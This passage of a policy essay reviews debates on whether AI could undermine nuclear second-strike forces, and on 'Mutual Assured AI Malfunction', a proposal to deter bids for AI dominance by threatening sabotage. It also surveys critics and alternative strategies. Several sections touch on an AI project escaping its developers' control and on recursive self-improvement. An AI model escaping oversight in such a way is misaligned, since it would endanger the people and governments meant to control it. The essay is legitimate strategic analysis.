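- AI-based intelligence could reveal where warheads, missiles and submarines are;
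- AI in military decision-making could make major wars more likely, partly by leaving people less time to think.

AI could help disarm a nuclear power only through intelligence and fast attacks on its nuclear forces. But deterrence could fail with every weapon intact if AI hurried generals into a war. Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), also expects AI to have a large effect on strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. Proving that submarines can still hide therefore would not settle whether AI makes nuclear war more likely.

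*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument, which is that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence will run out of money first. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is for engineering, legal and administrative work. A country with a large AI lead could then afford satellites to watch the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival would still pay the old prices for every new silo.

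His own figures suggest a smaller change. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research and overheads make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. Further savings would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects these too, and mentions satellite instruments that sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But even a tenfold cut would only bring his $10 million interceptor level with the $1 million missile. His example of a reversal, with interceptors at $100,000, requires a hundredfold cut. A much richer country might still win a race if interceptors and missiles cost the same, so his argument could hold with either enormous savings or a very unequal contest.

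### The case that it could not

Fearon's main objection is that the attacker would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as intended to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Replacing the people with machines would only add more hardware and software that might fail. Nobody can rehearse the attack, and although AGI could run better simulations, they would rest on guesses about what the rival keeps secret. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether AGI's forecasts were accurate or badly misleading.

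Submarines are the hardest targets. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that seawater blocks radar, and that they are getting quieter while commercial shipping makes the sea noisier. They are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided with one another. One that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026) also concludes that, even with AI, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent for now.

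Blocking the order to retaliate would not be reliable either. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, and some American, Russian and Chinese bunkers are at least 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was dead.

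Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the target might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon adds that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

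Missile defence has to track warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound alongside cheap decoys, and destroy them within half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon points out that a state could use underwater drones, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country as traffickers smuggle drugs.

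Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a deeper objection about sensor fusion, which means combining data from many sensors. A computer has to decide which faint readings come from the same object. Ten readings from one sensor can be paired with ten from another in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty with twenty in more than two billion billion. Computers can find the best match between two lists without trying every possibility, but nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every case for three or more lists. Geist argues that the version of this problem involved in a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer, including a quantum one.

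This seems too strong. A problem can be intractable in its worst cases and still have good approximate solutions in most real ones, and Winter-Levy was not sure he would go as far as Geist. But an approximate solution is much less useful to an attacker who must find everything. No computer can recover a signal that the sensors never picked up, either, which is presumably why Lin (2025) titled his review of Geist's book *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

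### Hiding and finding

Whether retaliatory forces survive depends on a contest between those who hide weapons and those who look for them. The searchers have sometimes done well. The Soviet submarines whose weakness Green documented were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, the US Navy could never find all of them at once.

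AI helps the searcher because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of mobile launchers, which China displays in parades, could go through this backlog and greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search or bomb.

AI also helps the side trying to hide its forces. A government can use it to work out which movements a rival's software will overlook, to feed false information into channels the rival monitors, or to make a decoy behave like the real thing. Geist calls such systems "fog-of-war machines", and Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, ranks them among the book's most inventive ideas. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) contrasts them with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's fear of a disarming strike, since better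 deception would preserve deterrence. Missile defences are also vulnerable to deception because they must learn to tell warheads from decoys using data from the rival's own tests, which the rival can stage to mislead them.

A country well behind in AI can still hide its launchers in many ways that need no AI. It can move them at night or under cloud, stretch netting over roads, and drive them faster. In open country, a launcher that leaves a known spot could be anywhere within a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since it left. Doubling the speed doubles the radius, which quadruples the area an attacker has to cover.

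The attacker also has to find nearly all of the defender's weapons within the same few minutes or hours, while the defender needs only a few to escape. The defender therefore stays safe if hiding and finding improve equally, but is in danger if finding improves much faster than hiding.

Winter-Levy recommends comparing how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has until now advanced slowly enough for states to keep their retaliatory forces safe, and that automated research could end this. The leading state would still need years to install sensors across an ocean or thousands of interceptors, and its rival would see them. But its software for analysing existing data could improve almost overnight without anyone outside noticing. If AI does leave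 a large nuclear force exposed for a time, the exposure would probably begin with such software, with the defender unaware that it needs to respond.

### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. On average one target survives, and it might be a submarine. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything, the attacker would have to fail against each target no more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

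The outcomes would not really be independent, however, because an attacker would probably look for many of the targets with the same satellites and software. In the extreme case, all 100 strikes depend on one breakthrough that has a 0.99 probability of working. The attacker destroys every target if it works and none if it fails. Each target is as likely to survive as before, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 0.37 to 0.99. Fearon's thousands of uncertain steps are therefore less reassuring if a single advance would solve many of them together.

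A shared failure has the opposite effect. Suppose AI raises the chance of destroying each target to 99.99 per cent, but there is a one-in-five chance that the rival has learned to fool the software, in which case half the targets escape. The chance of complete success is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. Making the weapons more accurate cannot raise this chance above 0.8.

| Assumption | Chance of destroying all 100 targets | Usual result if the attack falls short |
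|---|---|---|
| 99% for each target, independently | 37% | One or two targets survive |
| 99% for each, all depending on one breakthrough | 99% | All 100 survive |
| 99.99% for each, with a one-in-five chance of a shared failure | 79% | About 50 survive |

The attacker can measure its weapons' accuracy on a test range, but it has no similar way to find the chance that the rival has fooled it. It might therefore put its chance of success at 99 per cent when the true figure is 79.

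A defender can protect itself against a shared breakthrough by keeping several kinds of nuclear weapon, since a method of tracking submarines will not find a missile lorry in a Siberian forest. Britain lacks this protection because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. The United States also has silos and bombers, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that it keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that an enemy AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode confidence in a state's ability to retaliate. The United States would be among the countries with most to lose if AI made the oceans transparent, even though some Americans hope it will.

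### What a leader could know

People who argue about disarming strikes often treat three questions as one: whether a strike would work, whether a leader could be confident that it would, and whether a rival would fear it. The answers can differ. For example, a leader might not dare to rely on a strike that would work, or might be confident in one that would fail.

Lalwani asks us to imagine an official telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons without a trial run. Fearon guesses that better prospects for a first strike would rarely lead to a planned attempt, because the gain would seldom seem worth the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which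 each side fears that the other is about to strike.

How sure a leader must be also depends on what losses seem bearable. Many academic theorists think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest would still devastate the United States. American governments have long preferred a policy called damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty. Its supporters also argue that enemies will take American threats more seriously if they think the United States could limit its own losses.

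Supporters of damage limitation are right that if war is coming anyway, it is better to lose fewer cities. But it is hard to think of a dispute worth starting a war over if retaliation would destroy even two of the attacker's cities. AI that could destroy most of an arsenal but not all of it would therefore add little to the case for an unprovoked attack. It could still make leaders considerably more tempted to strike preemptively if they believed a full attack was coming, because a small retaliation would seem better than the full attack.

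Leaders might also overrate their own AI capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) says that people often overestimate a new technology at first, when they are also less likely to check for errors, and later trust it less than they should. Schneider's wargames, in which having a cyber weapon encouraged players to attack nuclear forces, suggest that early overconfidence could lead to an attack. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria 2026) predicts a "crisis of overconfidence" in nuclear affairs. Leaders can't test a disarming strike beforehand, which should make them cautious, but it also means that an overconfident leader won't be corrected by a failed test.

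### Fear without a working weapon

A threatened state would know even less than the attacker about the attacker's capabilities. It could count new interceptors but could not easily judge how well a rival's software interpreted satellite images. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing a 2018 RAND study by Geist and Andrew Lohn, note that the mere impression of such an ability might undermine mutual deterrence.

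The simplest response is to build more weapons. Suppose a government wants 20 warheads to survive any attack. If it believes its rival could destroy 90 per cent of its force, it needs 200 warheads. If it comes to believe that AI has raised that figure to 98 per cent, it needs 1,000. The rival then has to decide whether an arsenal five times as large is still meant only for retaliation.

Russia has already reacted to missile defence in a similar way. American defences could not have stopped a full Russian attack, but Fearon thinks that worries about them, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

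A government may also decide to fire sooner. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country launches its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects weapons that might not survive, but it leaves only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. AI could make such warnings more accurate, but Horowitz points out that designers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no record of real ones. An officer who strongly trusted the software might also be slower than Petrov to doubt it.

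Winter-Levy and Lalwani list other precautions that would make accidents more likely. A state might cut the number of steps needed to order a counterattack, or let the crews of mobile launchers fire on their own authority so that they need fewer radio messages. Driving the launchers faster would also raise the risk of a crash. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are particularly concerned about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly expect states to take very risky steps to preserve deterrence if AGI appears to threaten it.

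Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems. Schneider similarly found that vulnerable players were more willing to automate or delegate launches. If so, a leading state has a selfish reason not to frighten its rivals, because frightened states are the most likely to give machines or junior officers a role in starting a nuclear war. The United States declared in 2022 that humans would remain involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 it agreed with China that humans should control that decision. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) criticizes the nuclear powers for holding no sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice.

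Some precautions carry much less risk. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend searching nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, bringing AI and nuclear experts together inside government, and keeping lines of communication open between nuclear forces. They also want officials to be careful about calling AI a decisive weapon that their country must have first, since a rival may believe them.

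Pimpale doubts that building more weapons would protect a lagging state for long if its rival could counter each one more cheaply. A treaty might limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power available for military research, but the leader would have little reason to sign one that helped only the lagging state. The lagging state's remaining option is to try to reduce the AI lead itself by disrupting the leader's supplies or sabotaging its training runs. Pimpale thinks this could work only before the leader has trained the systems that make its lead overwhelming.

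## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

A state that is falling behind in AI might sabotage the leader as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think this prospect could help keep the peace. If every major power expected its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, perhaps none would attempt one. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and their proposal is probably the most widely discussed attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI.

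### What MAIM forbids

Under MAIM, states could still build capable AI and use it in ordinary business, but no state would be allowed to try to dominate the others through AI. The clearest case of such an attempt is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. AI already helps people with this research, but a recursion would need little human involvement. A state that started one a few months before its rivals might gain an enormous lead.

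The threat is that rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, and the other government has a chance to back down at each rung.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have a strong motive to sabotage the leading state's AI project, however competent that state was, because waiting looks worse whether or not it keeps control of its superintelligence. Losing control would put everyone in danger, but if the state kept control, everyone else would be at its mercy, much as the Aztecs were at the mercy of the conquistadors.

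Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) call it the default condition because its simplest form needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that spies and military hackers already have the job of watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats threatened sabotage as a possible default, in which governments might hold back their own developers to avoid provoking a rival.

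These facts are good evidence that states could sabotage one another's AI projects, but much weaker evidence that they would, or that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. David Abecassis raises this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to superintelligence development. He asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. A defender of MAIM can reasonably answer that no project has come close enough to superintelligence, but then nobody can test the claim until one does.

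Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the default to be stable if governments leave it alone. They propose several measures to steady it:

- governments should tell one another which AI projects they would find intolerable, and keep that conversation going as the technology changes;
- they should make the escalation ladder clear, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war;
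- they should put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people;
- they should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection itself as a drastic step;
- they should let rivals verify what their data centres are doing, so that nobody attacks one that merely runs a consumer chatbot.

Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can agree on limits they can reliably check.

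### MAIM beside MAD

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but MAIM works differently in almost every respect.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When the other side responds | After the act | Before the act succeeds |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites detect missiles within minutes | Rivals infer progress from spies and indirect signs |
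| Certainty of effect | Retaliation would almost certainly destroy cities | Sabotage might only delay the project |
| Survivability | Each side's nuclear weapons must be safe from attack | Each side's AI projects must stay open to attack |
| Cost to whoever attacks first | The loss of its own cities | Retaliation of unknown severity, possibly nuclear |

Fear of retaliation supports MAD but weakens MAIM. Under MAD, it deters a state from attacking first, because the state expects to lose its cities if it does. Under MAIM, the state that attacks first is the one enforcing the rule, so the more it fears retaliation, the less its rival needs to worry about sabotage. A government considering sabotage also has more reason to hold back than one that has just lost its cities to a nuclear attack, because it still has its cities to lose.

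Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made MAD effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious line, a visible sign that someone has crossed it, a known culprit, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether MAIM meets the other three, which are that the means of responding would survive, that the response would work, and that states can keep control of the technology itself.

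Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions are irrelevant because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever would cause the failure. They are right that MAIM can deter without anyone identifying the saboteur, and a saboteur who stays hidden also avoids retaliation. But they also want early acts of sabotage to warn a government that its project has gone too far, and a malfunction can't serve as that warning if nobody knows who caused it, or whether anyone did.

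The uncertain effect of sabotage is a more serious difference. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having rivals wreck it. If so, the state has little to lose by pursuing the programme.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *G* be what a state would gain from a successful bid for dominance, and *L* what it would lose, compared with never having tried, if sabotage stopped the bid. If *q* is the chance that sabotage works, then trying is worthwhile on average as long as

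*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful AI project and lose only its investment of 5 if sabotage stopped the project. It should try unless sabotage is more than about 95 per cent likely to work. If sabotage would lead to wider hostilities in which the state would lose 100, a 50 per cent chance of sabotage working is enough to deter it.

Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them, though he makes the case without arithmetic. In tabletop exercises he has joined, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept making progress at a slower pace. He infers that MAIM would have to threaten much broader harm to deter a determined state, which would make it far more dangerous. He admits that leaders who dislike risk might give up sooner than the arithmetic implies. The exercises are also weak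 evidence, because there were only a few and their designers had to guess how well sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a project. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less provocative methods. These benefits are more modest than the assured malfunction that MAIM is named for.

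### Has MAIM turned MAD upside down?

Mazarr later made a broader objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. In his view, nuclear peace rested on each superpower having weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither could carry one out successfully. MAIM requires both sides to remain able and ready to strike first. Wohlstetter spent the 1950s warning against forces that an enemy could destroy in one blow, yet Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave their AI projects exposed to attack.

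Whether Mazarr is right depends on what an AI project corresponds to in the nuclear case. If it corresponds to a nuclear arsenal, leaving both sides' projects exposed recreates Schelling's gunfight, in which whoever shoots first survives. If it corresponds to a city, MAIM looks more like MAD than Mazarr allows. MAD required each side to have protected weapons and exposed cities, and the superpowers' 1972 treaty limiting missile defences helped keep the cities exposed. Asking governments not to fortify their data centres serves the same purpose.

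For now an AI project is more like a city, in that it is valuable but the spies, hackers and missiles that could attack a rival's project mostly do not depend on it. A state that has just lost its own project could still wreck the other side's, so striking first does little to protect the attacker. This will change if AI becomes good enough to plan or block attacks. The project will then also be a means of attack and defence, and a state that finishes first may be able to prevent any later sabotage. Its rival would know that it was about to lose the chance to act. MAIM would therefore begin to fit Mazarr's description just as the danger became greatest.

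Mutual vulnerability also had a different cause in the nuclear case. In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that the superpowers remained vulnerable because physics made missile defence difficult, not because they wanted to be. Governments could not hide or armour cities, but they can partly hide or protect data centres, so MAIM would last only as long as they kept choosing not to.

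Hendrycks and Khoja think critics should stop measuring MAIM against MAD. They instead compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. They call these efforts "preemption", but the usual term is prevention, since the target is not about to strike. This comparison is better than the one with MAD in MAIM's name, and it also gives critics some useful history.

### The line nobody can see

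A threat to stop a forbidden project is useful only if other states can tell when one is under way. The detection of the first Soviet bomb makes some people confident that they could.

On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet nuclear test, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filter paper exposed to the air. The paper's radioactivity measured 85 counts a minute, above the 50 needed to raise an alarm. The monitoring service's previous 111 alarms had all had natural causes, but after this one, further flights collected more debris, and chemists found fresh fission products in it. Because some of these decay faster than others, the chemists could use their remaining proportions to date the explosion to the last days of August.

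But the filters detected a bomb that the Soviet Union had already finished. A state relying on MAIM has to recognise a project before it succeeds. American intelligence had failed to do that with the Soviet bomb, having expected the test to come most likely in 1953.

AI makes both tasks harder. Training a model releases no debris that would reveal it, and Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, doubts that great powers would see a rival nearing superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold gives the most detailed reasons for doubt in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs and training data may matter as much, and these leave little for a satellite to photograph. A data centre running thousands of automated researchers would also look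 much like one answering customers' questions when seen from outside.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 because it performed so well for its reported cost. The example is weaker than it seems, because DeepSeek had released a preview of a similar reasoning model two months earlier. The officials' surprise may have come more from inattention than from a lack of information. But a government that wanted to conceal its progress would not publish previews, and Arnold expects that such a government would spread false reports that it was behind.

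A country could mistake a rival's ordinary AI project for a bid for dominance, or fail to recognise a real bid. For example, it might misread a huge purchase of chips that the rival intends for an ordinary cloud computing service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five out of 100 large AI projects are real bids, and that analysts recognise 90 per cent of these but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the others. They will raise about 14 alarms, and about two-thirds will be false. If they set a stricter standard, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real bids.

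Abecassis adds that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better, since it learns about the model through the developers' reports and conversations. In the six crisis exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, players learned at the outset that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A real president would be unlikely to get such definite information.

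### Salami slices and useful vagueness

Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to act. Several critics worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. An AI company might let its systems do a fifth of its research this year, a third next year and most of it the year after, without any single step as distinct as a missile launch.

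Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, because a rival state with a huge fleet of AIs designing their successors would be doing something recognisably new. They say there would be time to respond, since most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks that some recursions might take only days or weeks, and that this red line leaves almost no room for error even if they take longer.

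The second reply is that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also work without defining it exactly.

Vagueness works in the first of these cases partly because a state could not mistake the forbidden act, bringing down a foreign power grid, for routine activity. AI companies, by contrast, automate a little more of their research every month for commercial reasons, and their governments may not know how far they have gone. If Rendall and colleagues are right, AI has already begun to speed up its own development, yet no government is known to have treated this as grounds for sabotage. The reply is more convincing if a recursion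 would start with a deliberate decision to remove people from the work, which a government could forbid or authorise.

Inspections would make the line clearer, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to see a dangerous project before it can credibly threaten it, but under MAIM it would gain that access by making the threat. Espionage could, however, provide enough information for an initial threat. Abecassis would prefer earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, but these would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

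### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A threat may not deter anyone if the government making it plainly does not want to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

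Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the real act of aggression, and that sabotage is a proportionate defence. They concede that few people see it this way yet, but mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the danger. A state that started with small measures could also prove its resolve gradually, without first having to convince anyone that it would risk a war.

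Threats of small-scale sabotage are believable because it takes few resources and is easy to deny, but for the same reasons it probably would not stop a well-funded project. Attacks large enough to stop one would be much harder to hide, and leaders would have good reason to fear retaliation. MAIM therefore needs an intermediate option that does lasting damage without starting a war. Whether one exists depends on how well AI companies protect themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

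The history of attacks on nuclear programmes also gives MAIM little support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States have repeatedly sabotaged or attacked Iran's programme, but none of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States decided against an attack when the target had a powerful ally or might have grown dangerous in a wider war, as China might have in 1964. No state has tried to destroy another nuclear power's most important strategic project. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a preventive war over AI is unlikely also counts against MAIM, because leaders would probably not carry out a threat if doing so was likely to start a war.

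Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) quantifies these doubts for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months at 60 per cent, and if that happened, the chance that Washington would back down at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they are useful because they separate three disagreements that critics often treat as one. For example, someone who thinks China would be content to follow a few months behind the United States disagrees with the first estimate, whatever they think about American resolve.

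### Reasons to hide

The threat of sabotage also encourages states to make their AI projects harder to monitor and attack, which would weaken the threat. A developer that expects attacks will want to scatter its computers, put them underground and tell outsiders as little as possible.

Iraq seems to have reacted this way after Israel destroyed its reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapons programme until the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The secret programme was much harder to find than the reactor, and Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted the work.

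Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might hide or fortify its project. They reply that this would take a great deal of money and time that could otherwise go to research, and would give others clear evidence of the state's hostile intentions, so they could consider stronger measures.

The first half of the reply is persuasive while AI needs huge data centres. If researchers learned to train the best models across many small sites, projects would be much easier to hide. The second half is harder to accept, because projects often have innocent reasons to protect themselves. Security that keeps out foreign saboteurs also keeps out thieves who want to sell a model to terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into AI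 projects and stop them without resorting to missiles. It is hard to imagine a company telling its customers, or a president telling voters, that they had deliberately left the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese spies.

### A hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection was that MAIM might produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Each government would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, without knowing when the critical moment had arrived. Arnold describes how this could spiral. Each side reasons that the other will attack if it thinks its rival is near superintelligence, so it concludes that it should attack first. Each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

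Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the pursuit of superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. On this view, MAIM's warnings, inspections and gradual steps give frightened governments a better option than attacking blindly.

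A declared policy of sabotage makes sense if governments already believe that a rival's superintelligence would be fatal to them. Their officials will then plan sabotage whether or not anyone publishes a theory of it, and a clear escalation ladder is safer than improvisation. But Mazarr sees no sign that the American or Chinese government thinks this way yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports of Chinese opinion describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If neither government yet fears a rival's superintelligence in this way, declaring the policy could create the fear it was meant to manage, since each would have to explain why it was preparing to attack the other's companies.

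The measures therefore deserve a separate judgment from the threat. Governments could discuss which projects they find intolerable, develop ways to inspect data centres and agree on how to avoid misreading accidents without threatening to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept limits on AI without some means of stopping violators, and they may be right. But this supports backing an agreement with a threat much more than it supports relying on a threat without an agreement.

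### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Three other proposals, all from RAND researchers, draw on different parts of Cold War history. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller reverses MAIM's problem and asks how a state could deter attacks on its own AI projects. He sorts the possible answers into three familiar approaches from deterrence theory.

Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, through concealment, stronger defences or spare capacity. It requires spending up front, and some of its measures would slow AI research. An AI industry also has so many weak points that protecting most of them may achieve little, because an attacker can target one of the others. Denial works especially badly against attacks that cost almost nothing, because even a tiny chance of success makes them worthwhile.

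Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with retaliation that would outweigh what it gains from the attack. The United States already has the armed forces for this, so the approach adds little expense, but it requires a believable threat and a way to identify the attacker. Damaging the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough. Mueller remarks that a state that is losing might gladly accept such damage if its opponent lost something more valuable.

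Reassurance makes leaving the other side alone more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders saw no tolerable future in peace, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. Sharing some technology or opening AI projects to inspection might help. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals trust actions more than words. Rivals may also suspect that a state will break a promise of future benefits, so benefits work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

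The approaches can conflict. A state cannot make its AI projects both as secure as possible to deter attackers and vulnerable enough to reassure them. Mueller therefore looks for measures that help one approach without harming the others, such as tracing covert attacks. He also advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do.

His framework indicates which facts would favor each strategy, but it does not predict which mixture will work. Denial deserves most of the effort if realistic tests show that AI research could continue after a serious attack, at a price companies would pay. Punishment becomes more promising as investigators get better at identifying attackers. The case for reassurance would be strongest if a rival's leaders feared being dominated more than they hoped to dominate, and responded to restraint with restraint.

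### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely mainly on denial. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, which a country can do only if its forces will survive. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop defences against new military uses of AI as rivals invent them. They intend the strategy to avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

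Resilience is much closer to Wohlstetter's lesson than MAIM is. It also relies less on intelligence agencies, because a country that can survive a surprise has less need to predict it. But the nuclear version worked because a submarine built in one decade could still survive in the next, whereas defences against AI might become obsolete in months. Resilience would also do nothing about a project that escaped its developers' control, since it would then be protecting the source of the danger.

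Evidence that progress is hard to observe favours Rideout over MAIM, as would a record of defenders quickly catching up with new AI-enabled attacks. If attackers with a lead of a few months repeatedly overwhelmed well-prepared defences, a country could not count on riding out the transition, and stopping the rival's project would look more attractive.

Mazarr calls his own alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

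1. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists with biological weapons.
2. Each would invest heavily in understanding the other's AI and in detecting misuse or loss of control.
3. The United States would keep developing and adopting AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
4. Society as a whole would become harder to hurt, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice in working through disruption.

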